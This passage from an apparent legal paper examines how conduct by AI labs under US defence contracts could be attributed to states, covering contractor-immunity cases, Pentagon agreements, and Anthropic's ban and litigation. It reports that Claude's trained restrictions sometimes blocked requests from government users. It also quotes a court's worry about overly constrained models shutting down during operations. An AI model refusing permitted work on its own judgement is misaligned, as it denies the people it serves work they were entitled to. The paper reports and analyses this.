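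Two Supreme Court decisions in 2026 narrowed the protection. *GEO Group v. Menocal*, decided in February, concerned a private immigration detention centre in Colorado whose detainees said the company had forced them to work and paid them only a dollar a day. According to Ballotpedia's *The GEO Group, Inc. v. Menocal*, the trial court rejected the Yearsley defence because the immigration agency had neither directed nor required those practices. GEO wanted to appeal immediately, but the Supreme Court ruled that it had to wait until the end of the case. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor “Immunity” Are Not Immediately Appealable* quotes Justice Elena Kagan's explanation that Yearsley "provides a defense to liability, not an immunity from suit". A contractor may now have to go through a full trial before learning whether the defence protects it.

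The second decision, the Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (April 2026), rejected the lower courts' broad rule for war zones. In 2016 a Taliban operative who worked for a Fluor subcontractor blew himself up at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, killing five people. A soldier disabled by the blast sued Fluor for negligent supervision. The Army had required contractors to hire Afghans and had approved this man, knowing of his past involvement with the Taliban. But its investigation blamed Fluor for failing to watch him, which let him take tools he did not need and walk around the base alone.

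The court voted six to three to allow the soldier's claim to proceed. It held that the government had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct, and that any wartime protection for contractors could cover only conduct or decisions that were fairly the military's own. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, fearing that juries would end up judging military policy because Fluor intended to blame the Army for letting the bomber onto the base.

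CACI had relied on several of these defences. In its March opinion, the Fourth Circuit rejected derivative immunity because CACI never argued that the government had authorised the specific conduct. It was not enough that interrogation in general fell within the contract. CACI also said that its interrogators were "borrowed servants", employees lent to the Army for whom the Army should answer. When the jury asked during deliberations whether control meant full control or some control, the judge told jurors to decide whether the Army alone, or both the Army and CACI, had power over the interrogation work. The jury rejected the defence, and the appeals court found enough evidence to support the jury because CACI's site manager had checked interrogators' qualifications, watched interrogations and reviewed some of their plans. The August decision vacated the whole opinion without considering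 whether these rulings were right, so none of them is binding any longer.

### Why a defence at home can be evidence abroad

To use these defences, a company has to prove that its conduct was closely connected to the government. A complaining state has to prove something similar under Article 8.

| Company's defence | What the company tries to prove | How a complaining state could use the proof |
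|---|---|---|
| Yearsley | The government validly authorised the specific act | Evidence that the company acted on instructions |
| Boyle | The government approved the precise design that caused the harm | Evidence that the state gave instructions on that design |
| Borrowed servant | The military controlled the employees' work at the relevant time | Evidence of direction or control |

If a national regulator fined a lab for the secret training run, the lab might escape the fine by producing a classified order from the defence ministry. That order would also be the best evidence another state could get that the government was responsible for the run. A government therefore has reason to dispute its contractor's account or to keep the documents secret. In the CACI case, the United States withheld the identities of interrogators and the interrogation plans as state secrets.

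However, governments do not always oppose their contractors. FBT Gibbons' *A Shield, Not an Escape Hatch* notes that the United States supported the detainees against GEO. In *Hencely*, though, the United States supported broad protection for contractors whose combat-related work fell within their contracts. Its position seems to have followed its interest in controlling litigation, and there is little sign that either side considered international attribution.

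A domestic ruling on liability does not settle whether conduct is attributable to the state under international law. A national court decides who must pay under national law, and it may reject a defence for reasons unrelated to attribution. In an 1804 case cited in *Hencely*, for example, the Supreme Court held a naval captain personally liable for seizing a Danish ship, even though he had acted on orders from the Secretary of the Navy, because the orders exceeded the president's powers. Under the modern rules, the seizure would still be an act of the United States, because the captain was a state organ and attribution does not depend on whether his orders were lawful.

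CACI's failure to prove authorisation would not clear the United States of responsibility. If the interrogators were exercising delegated governmental authority, their conduct would be attributable to the United States under Article 7 even if they disobeyed instructions. Freeman and Ghahremani extend this rule to any company with a sufficient link to the state. But Article 7 covers only state organs and bodies with governmental authority, so a state that relies on Article 8 must still connect its claim to conduct that the other state instructed, directed or controlled.

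A successful defence would not by itself prove attribution. The company has an interest in blaming the government, so an international tribunal would look for support in contracts, orders and officials' testimony, which domestic trials can produce. Alito warned in *Hencely* that Fluor might demand sensitive documents and cross-examine commanders. Such a lawsuit could be very useful to a foreign government with no access to a classified contract.

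Victims sometimes have a reason to argue that a contractor acted without state authority. After *Cisco*, the Abu Ghraib plaintiffs tried to show that their claims corresponded to piracy. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) reports that they compared CACI to pirates partly on the ground that it had acted without a sovereign's authority. That was a sensible way to preserve the claim against CACI, but it would have been awkward in a claim attributing the same conduct to the United States.

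### What states have accepted, paid and admitted

Governments have accepted attribution much more readily in general statements than in particular cases. The United States helped to write the Montreux Document, including Statement 7, less than five years after the abuses at Abu Ghraib. That same year, the Defense Department told its contractors that they should not expect to avoid accountability to third parties "by raising defenses based on the sovereignty of the United States". These positions are compatible because a company and a state can both be responsible. But the department was explaining when companies would have to pay, and it did not offer to pay in their place.

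The state has been well protected from victims' claims for money. In the CACI case, the Fourth Circuit held that the United States was immune from suit under the Alien Tort Statute, even for torture, which defeated CACI's attempt to make the government reimburse it for any damages. Human Rights Watch reported in 2023 that it had found no evidence that the US government had compensated people abused in American custody in Iraq. The US embassy did offer condolence payments to victims' families after Nisour Square, but such payments are a gesture of sympathy, not an admission of legal responsibility.

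Russia has admitted financing Wagner but not being responsible for what the group did in Mali. Mali has claimed credit for joint victories while playing down the contractors' part in them. In mid-2023 its foreign minister told the UN that no other foreign force was taking part in field operations, despite documentation to the contrary.

The industry's own complaints system, run by the International Code of Conduct Association, has no power to decide whether a company's client was responsible for a violation. Buzatu and Siebens report that people filed 33 complaints against association members between 2015 and early 2024, and that the association found violations by six companies.

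### Strict rules or no forum

*Bloody Battlefields, Clean Hands* (2026), a law journal article, blames the rules for this record. It argues that the International Court of Justice's tests do not suit the way states use contractors, and that they let states escape responsibility. The tests are complete dependence, for treating a group as a state organ, and effective control, under Article 8. The article would instead apply Article 5 to inherently governmental work. Wagner is good evidence for its criticism, since Russia could finance and tolerate the group while leaving operational decisions to its commanders. Abu Ghraib is some evidence too, because the worse the Army supervised CACI's interrogators, the weaker a claim based on control became.

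The other explanation is that the rules are mostly sound but victims and foreign governments have nowhere to use them. The International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and the United States withdrew its general acceptance during the Nicaragua case. Individuals cannot sue there, so they depend on a government willing to take up their claim, and Iraq's was in no position to do so in 2003. Victims could instead sue the company in American courts, but *Cisco* removed the claim on which the Abu Ghraib plaintiffs had won. *Hencely* has made claims under the law of individual US states easier to bring, but those plaintiffs had dropped theirs years earlier.

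The lack of a forum explains more of the record than strict attribution tests do. An international court could have found the United States responsible for the military police at Abu Ghraib under existing rules, and there was a serious argument under Article 5 for holding it responsible for the interrogators too. Strict tests may have discouraged some claims, but they did not decide these questions, because nobody brought them before an international court.

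The strictness of the attribution rules is itself a problem when the relationship is covert. Even a court with full jurisdiction would struggle to attribute Wagner's conduct in Mali to Russia on the public evidence. The secret training run falls somewhere between these cases. There would be a contract with the lab, which is better evidence than Russia left in Mali, but a complaining state would need a way to obtain it and a tribunal with jurisdiction.

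## What government contracts with AI labs require

A state trying to attribute the secret training run to a government would start with the lab's contract. Most of the public evidence on such contracts comes from the United States. The Intercept's lawsuit produced more than 400 pages of Pentagon contract documents, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon brought more evidence into court. The court papers call the Defense Department the Department of War, a name it has used since September 2025.

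### The July 2025 agreements

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 14 July 2025, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). A ceiling is the most the government may spend, and it can commit far less. Poulson reported in spring 2026 that the Pentagon had committed only about $2 million to OpenAI under its award (*OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*).

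The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". According to Biddle, the intended uses included warfighting, automated decision-making, logistics and intelligence.

The agreements look more like joint research than a software purchase. Under an information-sharing clause, the Pentagon may give the labs test data for military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the labs comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and brief it on how well their models perform and how they expect the technology to develop. Google also agreed to hold classified and unclassified briefings for the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI.

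Engineers and policy experts from all four companies also join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. The labs must forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest and that the government should rely on independent assessments.

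The contracts' stated aim for this exchange is "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" in areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. This is the reported term closest to the secret training run, because it concerns how labs develop models as well as how the military uses them. A lab that has seen the Pentagon's test data and threat briefings may well train its next model differently. But Biddle reports no clause that lets the Pentagon order a training run or set its size, and nothing like the "direction and control" clause in CACI's contract. Later versions of the agreements add deliverables that the government redacted, so the full contracts may give the Pentagon more power than the public text shows.

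### OpenAI's engineers and the classified networks

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted the labs' models on its classified networks, which required new contract terms. OpenAI's amended contract, dated 27 February 2026, provides for company engineers to work inside the military, helping government staff install and use the system. They can go to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, which are the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as cyberwarfare. They can also go to theatre components, which are closer to the operations themselves. The engineers' legal position depends largely on who directs their daily work, which the published part of the clause does not settle.

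The same amendment has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. It might show whether OpenAI or the military supervises the system, so a state bringing a complaint would particularly want to read it. The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but this is weak evidence that their contracts differ from OpenAI's, because The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts.

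OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) publishes some of the contract's terms, including three "red lines". The models may not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or to make high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scores. OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud and does not install them on "edge devices" (hardware in the field, such as drones). It also runs a "safety stack" that includes classifiers, which are programs that check whether a use crosses a red line. OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over this software and may update it. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances stay involved, and the company may end the contract if the government breaks its terms.

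If this description is accurate, OpenAI keeps running part of the system long after the military starts using it. That strengthens the case for calling OpenAI a military contractor, although the company presents the arrangement mainly as a way to enforce its own limits.

### The "minimal refusal rates" document

One phrase in The Intercept's documents suggests that the Pentagon tried to change how a model behaves. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that a version of OpenAI's contract numbered P00003 called for a system with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would rarely decline a military request. OpenAI appeared to accept an expanded P00003 in a separate document that both sides signed on 6 February 2026.

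OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that they agreed to the phrase. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the Pentagon proposed it in a draft, but OpenAI rejected it and the final contract does not include it. A Pentagon official suggested that there might be "wires crossing" between the released papers and the executed contract.

The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. When it asked whether P00003 was final, a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason to read its account with some care, but the lawyer's reversal does not depend on The Intercept's interpretation.

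By OpenAI's own account, the Pentagon asked for a model that seldom refuses. It is less clear whether OpenAI agreed. The February signatures support The Intercept's account, but the two sides could have signed a version of P00003 with different wording. It is also unclear whether such a term would count as an instruction under international law. A foreign government would first have to establish which text was in force, and for a time the Pentagon's own lawyer could not do that.

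### How Anthropic's restrictions led to a ban

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about what a lab may refuse. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

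In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law was not written with AI's surveillance capabilities in mind. On 9 January 2026, while the talks continued, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

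The Pentagon also came to suspect that Anthropic wanted a say in operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic had offered exceptions to its restrictions if the military asked for permission in real time. Michael later described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". An Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, which media reports in the court record identified as the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to that use.

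On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats conflict, since the designation would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security and the Act would treat it as essential. A compulsory order would make it much clearer than a negotiated contract that the company was carrying out the government's decision.

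Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with Anthropic, even those unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on two laws.

### What Anthropic could control

The litigation produced unusually clear evidence about who controls a deployed model. The district court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" Claude once it was on the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic also could not see what military users asked the model. The restrictions in its usage policy were purely contractual, so Anthropic might never have found out if the military had broken them. Consistent with the court's findings, Amodei told Bloomberg he did not know whether Claude had been involved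 in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren.

Anthropic had more influence before delivery. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court's decision in the company's other case, emphasises that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had sometimes stopped the model from doing what government users asked. This happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although the district court noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic worked to fix the problem. Claude Gov does not change after delivery, and each new version has to pass tests by the Pentagon and cloud providers before use. But a government that wants up-to-date models must keep accepting new versions that the lab has trained.

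### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges to designations under one of the laws, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It brought the rest of its case in California, where Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. The D.C. Circuit ruled against the company by two votes to one on 25 September.

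| | District court, California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| What the court reviewed | The president's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under section 3252, a defence procurement law | The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the 2018 Act |
| Who can pose a risk under the law | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Did Anthropic meet the definition? | No | Yes |
| Why did the government act? | To retaliate for Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
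| Was the notice adequate? | No, Anthropic should have had a hearing first | Yes, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |

The rulings on the two statutes are compatible. Section 3252 concerns an adversary who may sabotage or "subvert" a system, while the 2018 Act also covers any person who may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The majority held that the broader definition required no bad motive. It accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but still found a risk, because the company could restrict what Claude did. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly"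 during military operations.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", which appears in the same list as "sabotage", meant deliberate and deceptive subversion and could not cover a supplier's open enforcement of its terms. Her argument has considerable merit. Changing "an adversary" to "any person" widens the class of people who can pose a risk, but it gives a court much less guidance on which acts count.

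The findings on motive are harder to reconcile. Some of the difference arises because only Lin considered the president's ban and the order to contractors, which went far beyond choosing a supplier. But Hegseth made both designations on the same day, after the same negotiations, and the courts still reached opposite conclusions about whether he was punishing Anthropic for its speech. Neither decision overrides the other. Vincent quotes Michael calling the D.C. Circuit "a higher court", which is correct, but it does not hear appeals from California.

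For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its own contracts and subcontracts for Pentagon work, but Lin's orders block the wider measures. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the separate order in which she permanently barred those measures but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Michael said in September that the military had already moved about 90 per cent of its classified work to other models.

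The D.C. Circuit's ruling may not be final, because Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

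The ruling also affects labs that were not part of the case. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk a designation of its own. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) similarly describes the 2018 Act as a potentially coercive tool. CCIA, a technology trade association, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but its concern follows fairly directly from the majority's reasoning. OpenAI says it can update the classifiers around its models while the military is using them, which would give it more technical power to "deny" a function than Anthropic had. If the Pentagon objected to those classifiers, it could make the same argument against OpenAI. A lab's right to refuse may therefore be much weaker in practice than its contract suggests.

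### What "any lawful use" permits

The Pentagon replaced Anthropic before the courts had ruled. Martin (2026) reported in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* that on 1 May the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, SpaceX and Reflection, a start-up that makes open-source models. The agreements put the companies' systems on classified networks for "lawful operational use".

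A term of this kind lets the military use the model for any lawful task, but does not by itself order anything. The lab gives up the right to object to particular lawful uses. In practice, the government's own lawyers will usually decide first what is lawful, often in secret.

The Pentagon said it did not want to do what Anthropic feared. In Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell called mass surveillance of Americans illegal and said the department did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". If that is right, the two sides disagreed less about what the military would do in 2026 than about who would set the limits later. Anthropic's restrictions would have held even if the law changed.

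OpenAI's contract permits "all lawful purposes" but adds that the system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI maintains that the contract locks in the laws and policies of early 2026, so later changes would not loosen the limits. In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, Howard and Versweyveld (2026) conclude from the published language and a long line of Supreme Court precedent that OpenAI appears to be wrong.

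The published text supports them. The contract cites a Pentagon directive dated January 2023 in its sentence on testing, but its sentence on human control has no date. If the Pentagon stopped requiring human control, the contract's restriction could therefore end too. OpenAI's decision to keep its models off edge devices might then be the more reliable safeguard.

On 2 March 2026, after the signing, OpenAI announced stronger limits on surveillance. The new wording prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including through personal data that the government buys from companies. But it begins with the phrase "consistent with applicable laws", and it protects only US persons and nationals, so a foreign government could not rely on it to protect its own citizens.

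The word "lawful" in these contracts may refer only to domestic law, which is a problem for an AI agreement between states. Suppose the United States promised other states not to use models for some purpose but never wrote the promise into its own law. The Pentagon could argue that the use was still lawful under its contract, and the lab would have little basis for refusing, even though the United States would be breaking its promise.

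### Intelligence, cyber operations and other countries

Smaller contracts can matter as much as the $200 million awards. Poulson found that OpenAI had a $3.5 million contract to provide "AI platform training" to US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch. It was then OpenAI's largest public payout from the federal government. Paul Nakasone, a former head of Cyber Command, sits on OpenAI's board.

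Cyber Command's contract was active on 2 March 2026, when OpenAI announced that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would not use its services without a new agreement. The contract and the announcement do not strictly conflict, because Cyber Command is a military command, not an intelligence agency. But the same person has led both Cyber Command and the NSA, as Nakasone did, and a contract that excludes one of them may do little to separate their work. Training staff to use a model is also quite different from running a cyber operation, so the contract is weak evidence about OpenAI's part in any attack.

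Poulson reports that Anthropic has collaborated with the Central Intelligence Agency since at least late 2023. In April 2026, while the Pentagon still called Anthropic a risk, news reports cited by the district court indicated that the NSA was beginning to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with strong cyber capabilities. The NSA is part of the Defense Department. A complaining state should therefore look at each agency's arrangements with a lab, since a public break may not cover all of them.

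Poulson reports that Anthropic has also worked with Australia's Office of National Intelligence over the same period, but he gives no contract terms. In the Montreux Document's vocabulary, Australia would be the contracting state and the United States the home state. In an older example, Israel's government awarded Google and Amazon Project Nimbus in 2021, a cloud-computing contract worth about $1.2 billion that also covers the defence establishment. Israel would be the contracting state, though buying cloud services is a looser relationship than developing military prototypes together.

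Secrecy partly results from the type of contract. The Pentagon often buys AI through "other transaction agreements", which fall outside the ordinary federal procurement rules. Poulson notes that the main public spending website does not have to list these agreements and that the remaining database now requires a login. Even an unclassified contract can therefore go unnoticed, as OpenAI's work for Cyber Command did.

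### The terms compared

The table sets out the known terms of the three best-documented arrangements. State-led AI programmes could use quite different ones.

| | Prototype agreements, 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Gov, before the ban | OpenAI on classified networks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state may order | Prototypes, briefings, exercises and risk forecasts | Any use outside the two prohibited ones; it may also request changes to new versions | Any lawful use within the contract's limits, and help from embedded engineers |
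| What the lab may refuse | Not known from the published terms | Mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, by contract only | Uses that cross its red lines, though some limits depend on current law; it may terminate if the government breaches the terms |
| Who runs the system | The lab develops prototypes with feedback from the Pentagon | The Pentagon and its contractors; Anthropic has no access after delivery | Military users, with OpenAI running the safety stack in the cloud |
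| What is secret | Deliverables added in later versions | The military's prompts, even from Anthropic | The whole oversight section and much of the remaining text |

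## Whose act it is: military users, embedded engineers and the lab itself

Suppose an American officer approves an air strike on a building that a lab's model identified as an arms store, but which is in fact a clinic. The lab trained the model two years before the strike. One of its engineers adjusted the system at the officer's headquarters a month before the strike, and its staff updated the cloud software around the model that morning. The rules on attribution apply to each of these acts separately, so a complaining state first has to decide which of them broke the law.

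Whose act it is depends on what the rule forbids. The law of war forbids certain attacks, and the officer approved this one. If the rule is instead an agreement that limits the training of AI models, the relevant act is the training, which perhaps only the lab's staff did. The table sorts a lab's possible involvement into four situations, and one event can combine several of them.

| Situation | Who acts | Does the lab's conduct need attributing? |
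|---|---|---|
| Soldiers or officials use a model | A state organ | No, the use is already the state's own act |
| Lab staff work inside a military unit | The embedded engineers | Yes, unless they are soldiers themselves |
| The lab runs or updates a system for the state from its own premises | The lab | Yes |
| The lab does unrelated commercial work | The lab | No, there is nothing to connect it to the state |

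### When soldiers use the model

Soldiers are state organs, so what they do on duty with an AI system is an act of the state. Zigane (2026), in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, applies Article 4 this way to the Israeli, Russian and Ukrainian armed forces. It makes no difference who built the system. If soldiers shoot a civilian with a commercially made rifle, the shooting is an act of the state even if the gunmaker's conduct is not, and the same applies when soldiers use a lab's model.

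Boutin (2023), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, reaches the same result but thinks the reasoning needs more care. In Boutin's view, attribution requires human conduct that helped to cause the violation. An officer who has seconds to approve a machine's recommendation, and no real means of checking it, may contribute too little to count. Boutin therefore looks for the person whose choices affected the outcome. For a vision aid, that person is the soldier, provided the soldier can see the same scene. For an air defence system that fires automatically once activated, the decisive choice was to activate it and set its limits. Many targeting systems fall between these cases, and for them the decision to adopt the system may be a firmer basis for attribution than the operator's approval.

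It rarely matters for attribution which of these people a court identifies as the one who acted, because operators, commanders and ministers are all state organs. Attribution would be harder if a developer at a private lab made the decisive choice. Even then, someone in the government decided to deploy the system, and Boutin argues that deploying it without checking its reliability can contribute directly to a violation.

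Boutin also considers future systems so autonomous that no human choice explains what they do. A court could treat such a system itself as an agent of the state under Article 8. Boutin is wary of this because it suggests that machines have legal or moral standing, and would rather keep humans in the account of responsibility.

Under Article 4, a state can complain about the clinic strike without proving what the contract said or that the Pentagon controlled the lab. The strike is also much easier to see from outside than a classified contract. Many debates about attributing a lab's conduct are therefore unnecessary when the alleged wrong is something soldiers did with its product.

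In some cases, the lab's conduct matters as well as the officer's. Many lawyers accept that an honest and reasonable mistake about a target does not violate the law of war. If the officer had good reason to trust the system, the strike might be lawful, and the complaint would have to be about the engineer who adjusted the system carelessly. The lab's conduct also matters if no soldier takes part, for example when a company employee launches a cyber operation on the military's behalf.

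Buying a model is also an act of the state. Boutin points out that when state organs develop or acquire AI, their conduct can be attributed to the state without much difficulty. An agreement that prohibited governments from acquiring undeclared models would therefore apply directly to a ministry that bought one. The secret training run is different because the states' promise concerned training, and signing a contract, though the ministry's own act, is not training.

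### Engineers inside a military unit

OpenAI's contract allows its engineers to work in US combatant commands. If one of them breaks a rule there, the obvious routes to try for state responsibility are the first two in the Montreux Document. They cover people the state has incorporated into its armed forces and members of units under a command responsible to the state.

Incorporation is mostly a question of paperwork, and a security clearance and a desk at headquarters do not amount to enrolment.

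The command route depends more on the facts. The definition in Additional Protocol I requires a command that answers to the state for its subordinates' conduct, and an internal disciplinary system. An engineer would therefore have to be the commander's subordinate, not just work beside the commander's staff. It would be good evidence of this if the commander gave the engineer orders directly, without going through the lab, and could punish disobedience. Holding a post that the unit needed to carry out its military task would also be evidence.

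A state's power to remove an embedded engineer would be weak evidence that the engineer is part of its armed forces. The Montreux Document recommends that all contracting states be able to veto or remove individual contractor staff, so if that power were enough, staff under any contract that followed the recommendation would count as soldiers. In its comments on the document, the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs says that contractors usually work outside the chain of command and rarely qualify as members of the armed forces.

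CACI's interrogators at Abu Ghraib came closer to meeting this test than any lab engineer is known to have come. They formally reported to a military section leader, but CACI also had its own site manager, and the Army supervised the interrogators poorly, so a claim that they belonged to a unit under military command would have been arguable at best.

The claim is weaker still for OpenAI's engineers, at least on the published terms. Under those terms, the engineers help enforce the company's own limits on a commander's use of the model, and they report to an employer that can end the contract, so they do not look like the commander's subordinates. This assessment could change if the redacted section on oversight puts them under military orders.

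Most embedded engineers fit an existing category in the laws of war: civilians who accompany the armed forces without belonging to them. The Third Geneva Convention entitles these civilians to prisoner-of-war status if the enemy captures them in an international armed conflict. According to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, they must provide a service to the armed forces and not merely to the state. An engineer at a combatant command could qualify, while one who served a civilian intelligence agency would not.

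*Passing the Buck* (Hoppe, 2008) proposes a broader reading, under which certain contractors who exercise coercive functions can count as part of the armed forces. It bases this on a customary rule found in the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare and in Additional Protocol I. The hiring state would then answer for these contractors as it does for its soldiers. This could have covered the Abu Ghraib interrogators, but it would do little to support a claim about embedded engineers. Installing a language model for military planners involves no coercion, although operating an armed drone's software during an attack might.

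Mouratidi examines a related question, whether lab employees take a direct part in hostilities. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they do so. On a narrow interpretation, a person's work must cause harm in a single causal step or form an integral part of a coordinated military operation, and maintaining equipment may not be enough. Mouratidi thinks there is a plausible argument for direct participation only in the case of "forward deployed engineers", the industry's name for embedded engineers. The law is unsettled even for people who supply cyber weapons. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide to the law on cyber operations, records that its experts could not agree whether someone takes a direct part by supplying malware knowing that it will be used in attacks but not against whom.

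Whether a person directly participates in hostilities does not determine whether their acts are attributable to a state. A civilian can join a battle without acting for any state, and an army cook is a state organ even if he never fights. If an embedded engineer is neither enrolled in the armed forces nor under military command, a complaining state would have to show that the engineer exercised delegated authority or acted on the other state's instructions or under its direction or control.

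### Executives in uniform: Detachment 201

The US Army has incorporated a few technology executives into its forces. Its announcement, *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025), described a new Army Reserve unit in which they would serve part-time as senior advisers. The first four were due to take their oaths as lieutenant colonels on 13 June 2025. MeriTalk listed them as Shyam Sankar and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta; Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, OpenAI's chief research officer until November 2024.

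Three more executives joined the corps in June 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026). They were Dane Knecht of Cloudflare, Sam Pullara of the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures, and Serkan Piantino, a co-founder of Facebook's AI research group. By then the Army was describing Weil as a former OpenAI executive.

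When on duty, these officers are organs of the United States under Article 4, and the incorporation route in the Montreux Document also applies to them. DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026) quotes Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, saying that the first group worked with units "in uniform, not in their civilian capacity". They advised on munitions supply chains and on adapting self-driving technology for aerial and maritime robots, and helped plan the deployment of software developers to operational units such as the 4th Infantry Division. If a soldier and a company employee wrote the same code in that division, only the soldier's work would automatically be attributed to the state.

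A reserve commission makes the officer, but not the officer's employer, an organ of the state. Under Article 4, in the text published by the United Nations, an organ includes any person or entity that has that status under the state's internal law. The Army can therefore commission an executive without changing the legal status of the company. If the status extended to employers, every company that employs a reservist would be part of the state.

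The officer's civilian decisions remain private for a similar reason. Article 4 covers what an organ does in an official capacity, and an executive who approves a product launch is acting for the company. The older rule that Hoppe relies on makes a warring state responsible for "all acts" by people in its armed forces, but it concerns violations of the law of war. It would not make a peacetime training run at a part-time officer's company an act of the state.

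The Army has tried to keep the two roles apart. An Army spokesperson told DefenseScoop that members of the detachment must stay out of any matter that affects their financial interests, that lawyers review each task and that the law bars members from choosing vendors. Miller gave the example of Sankar, who could not work on AI programmes as a reservist but had helped the Army with talent management. The Army adopted these safeguards to prevent conflicts of interest, a concern that defence analysts and officials had raised with Military.com. The safeguards also make it less likely that an officer will use their rank to give their own company orders.

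Even if an officer broke the rules by giving an order, it could still be an act of the United States under Article 7, provided the officer gave it in an official capacity. The company's compliance might then also be attributable to the United States, because the company would have acted on a state organ's instructions. If the same person gave the same order as the company's chief technology officer, it would be purely private. A tribunal would have to look at how the person gave the order, including whether it went through military channels and whether the person invoked military authority.

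More lab employees may eventually hold such commissions. The Army has cut the time it takes to bring in directly commissioned specialists from more than 18 months to about six. Harper (2026) reports in *Navy's new innovation unit seen as key pipeline for bringing private sector* that the Navy also wants to commission technology experts directly into its Reserve. A lab would remain a private company even if many of its employees were reserve officers.

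### Supplier or service provider

A lab that works from its own premises can object that it is only a supplier. Armies buy rifles and aircraft from private companies, and these purchases alone do not make the manufacturer's conduct the state's. On this view, a model is also equipment, so the state is responsible for using it but not for the company's work on it.

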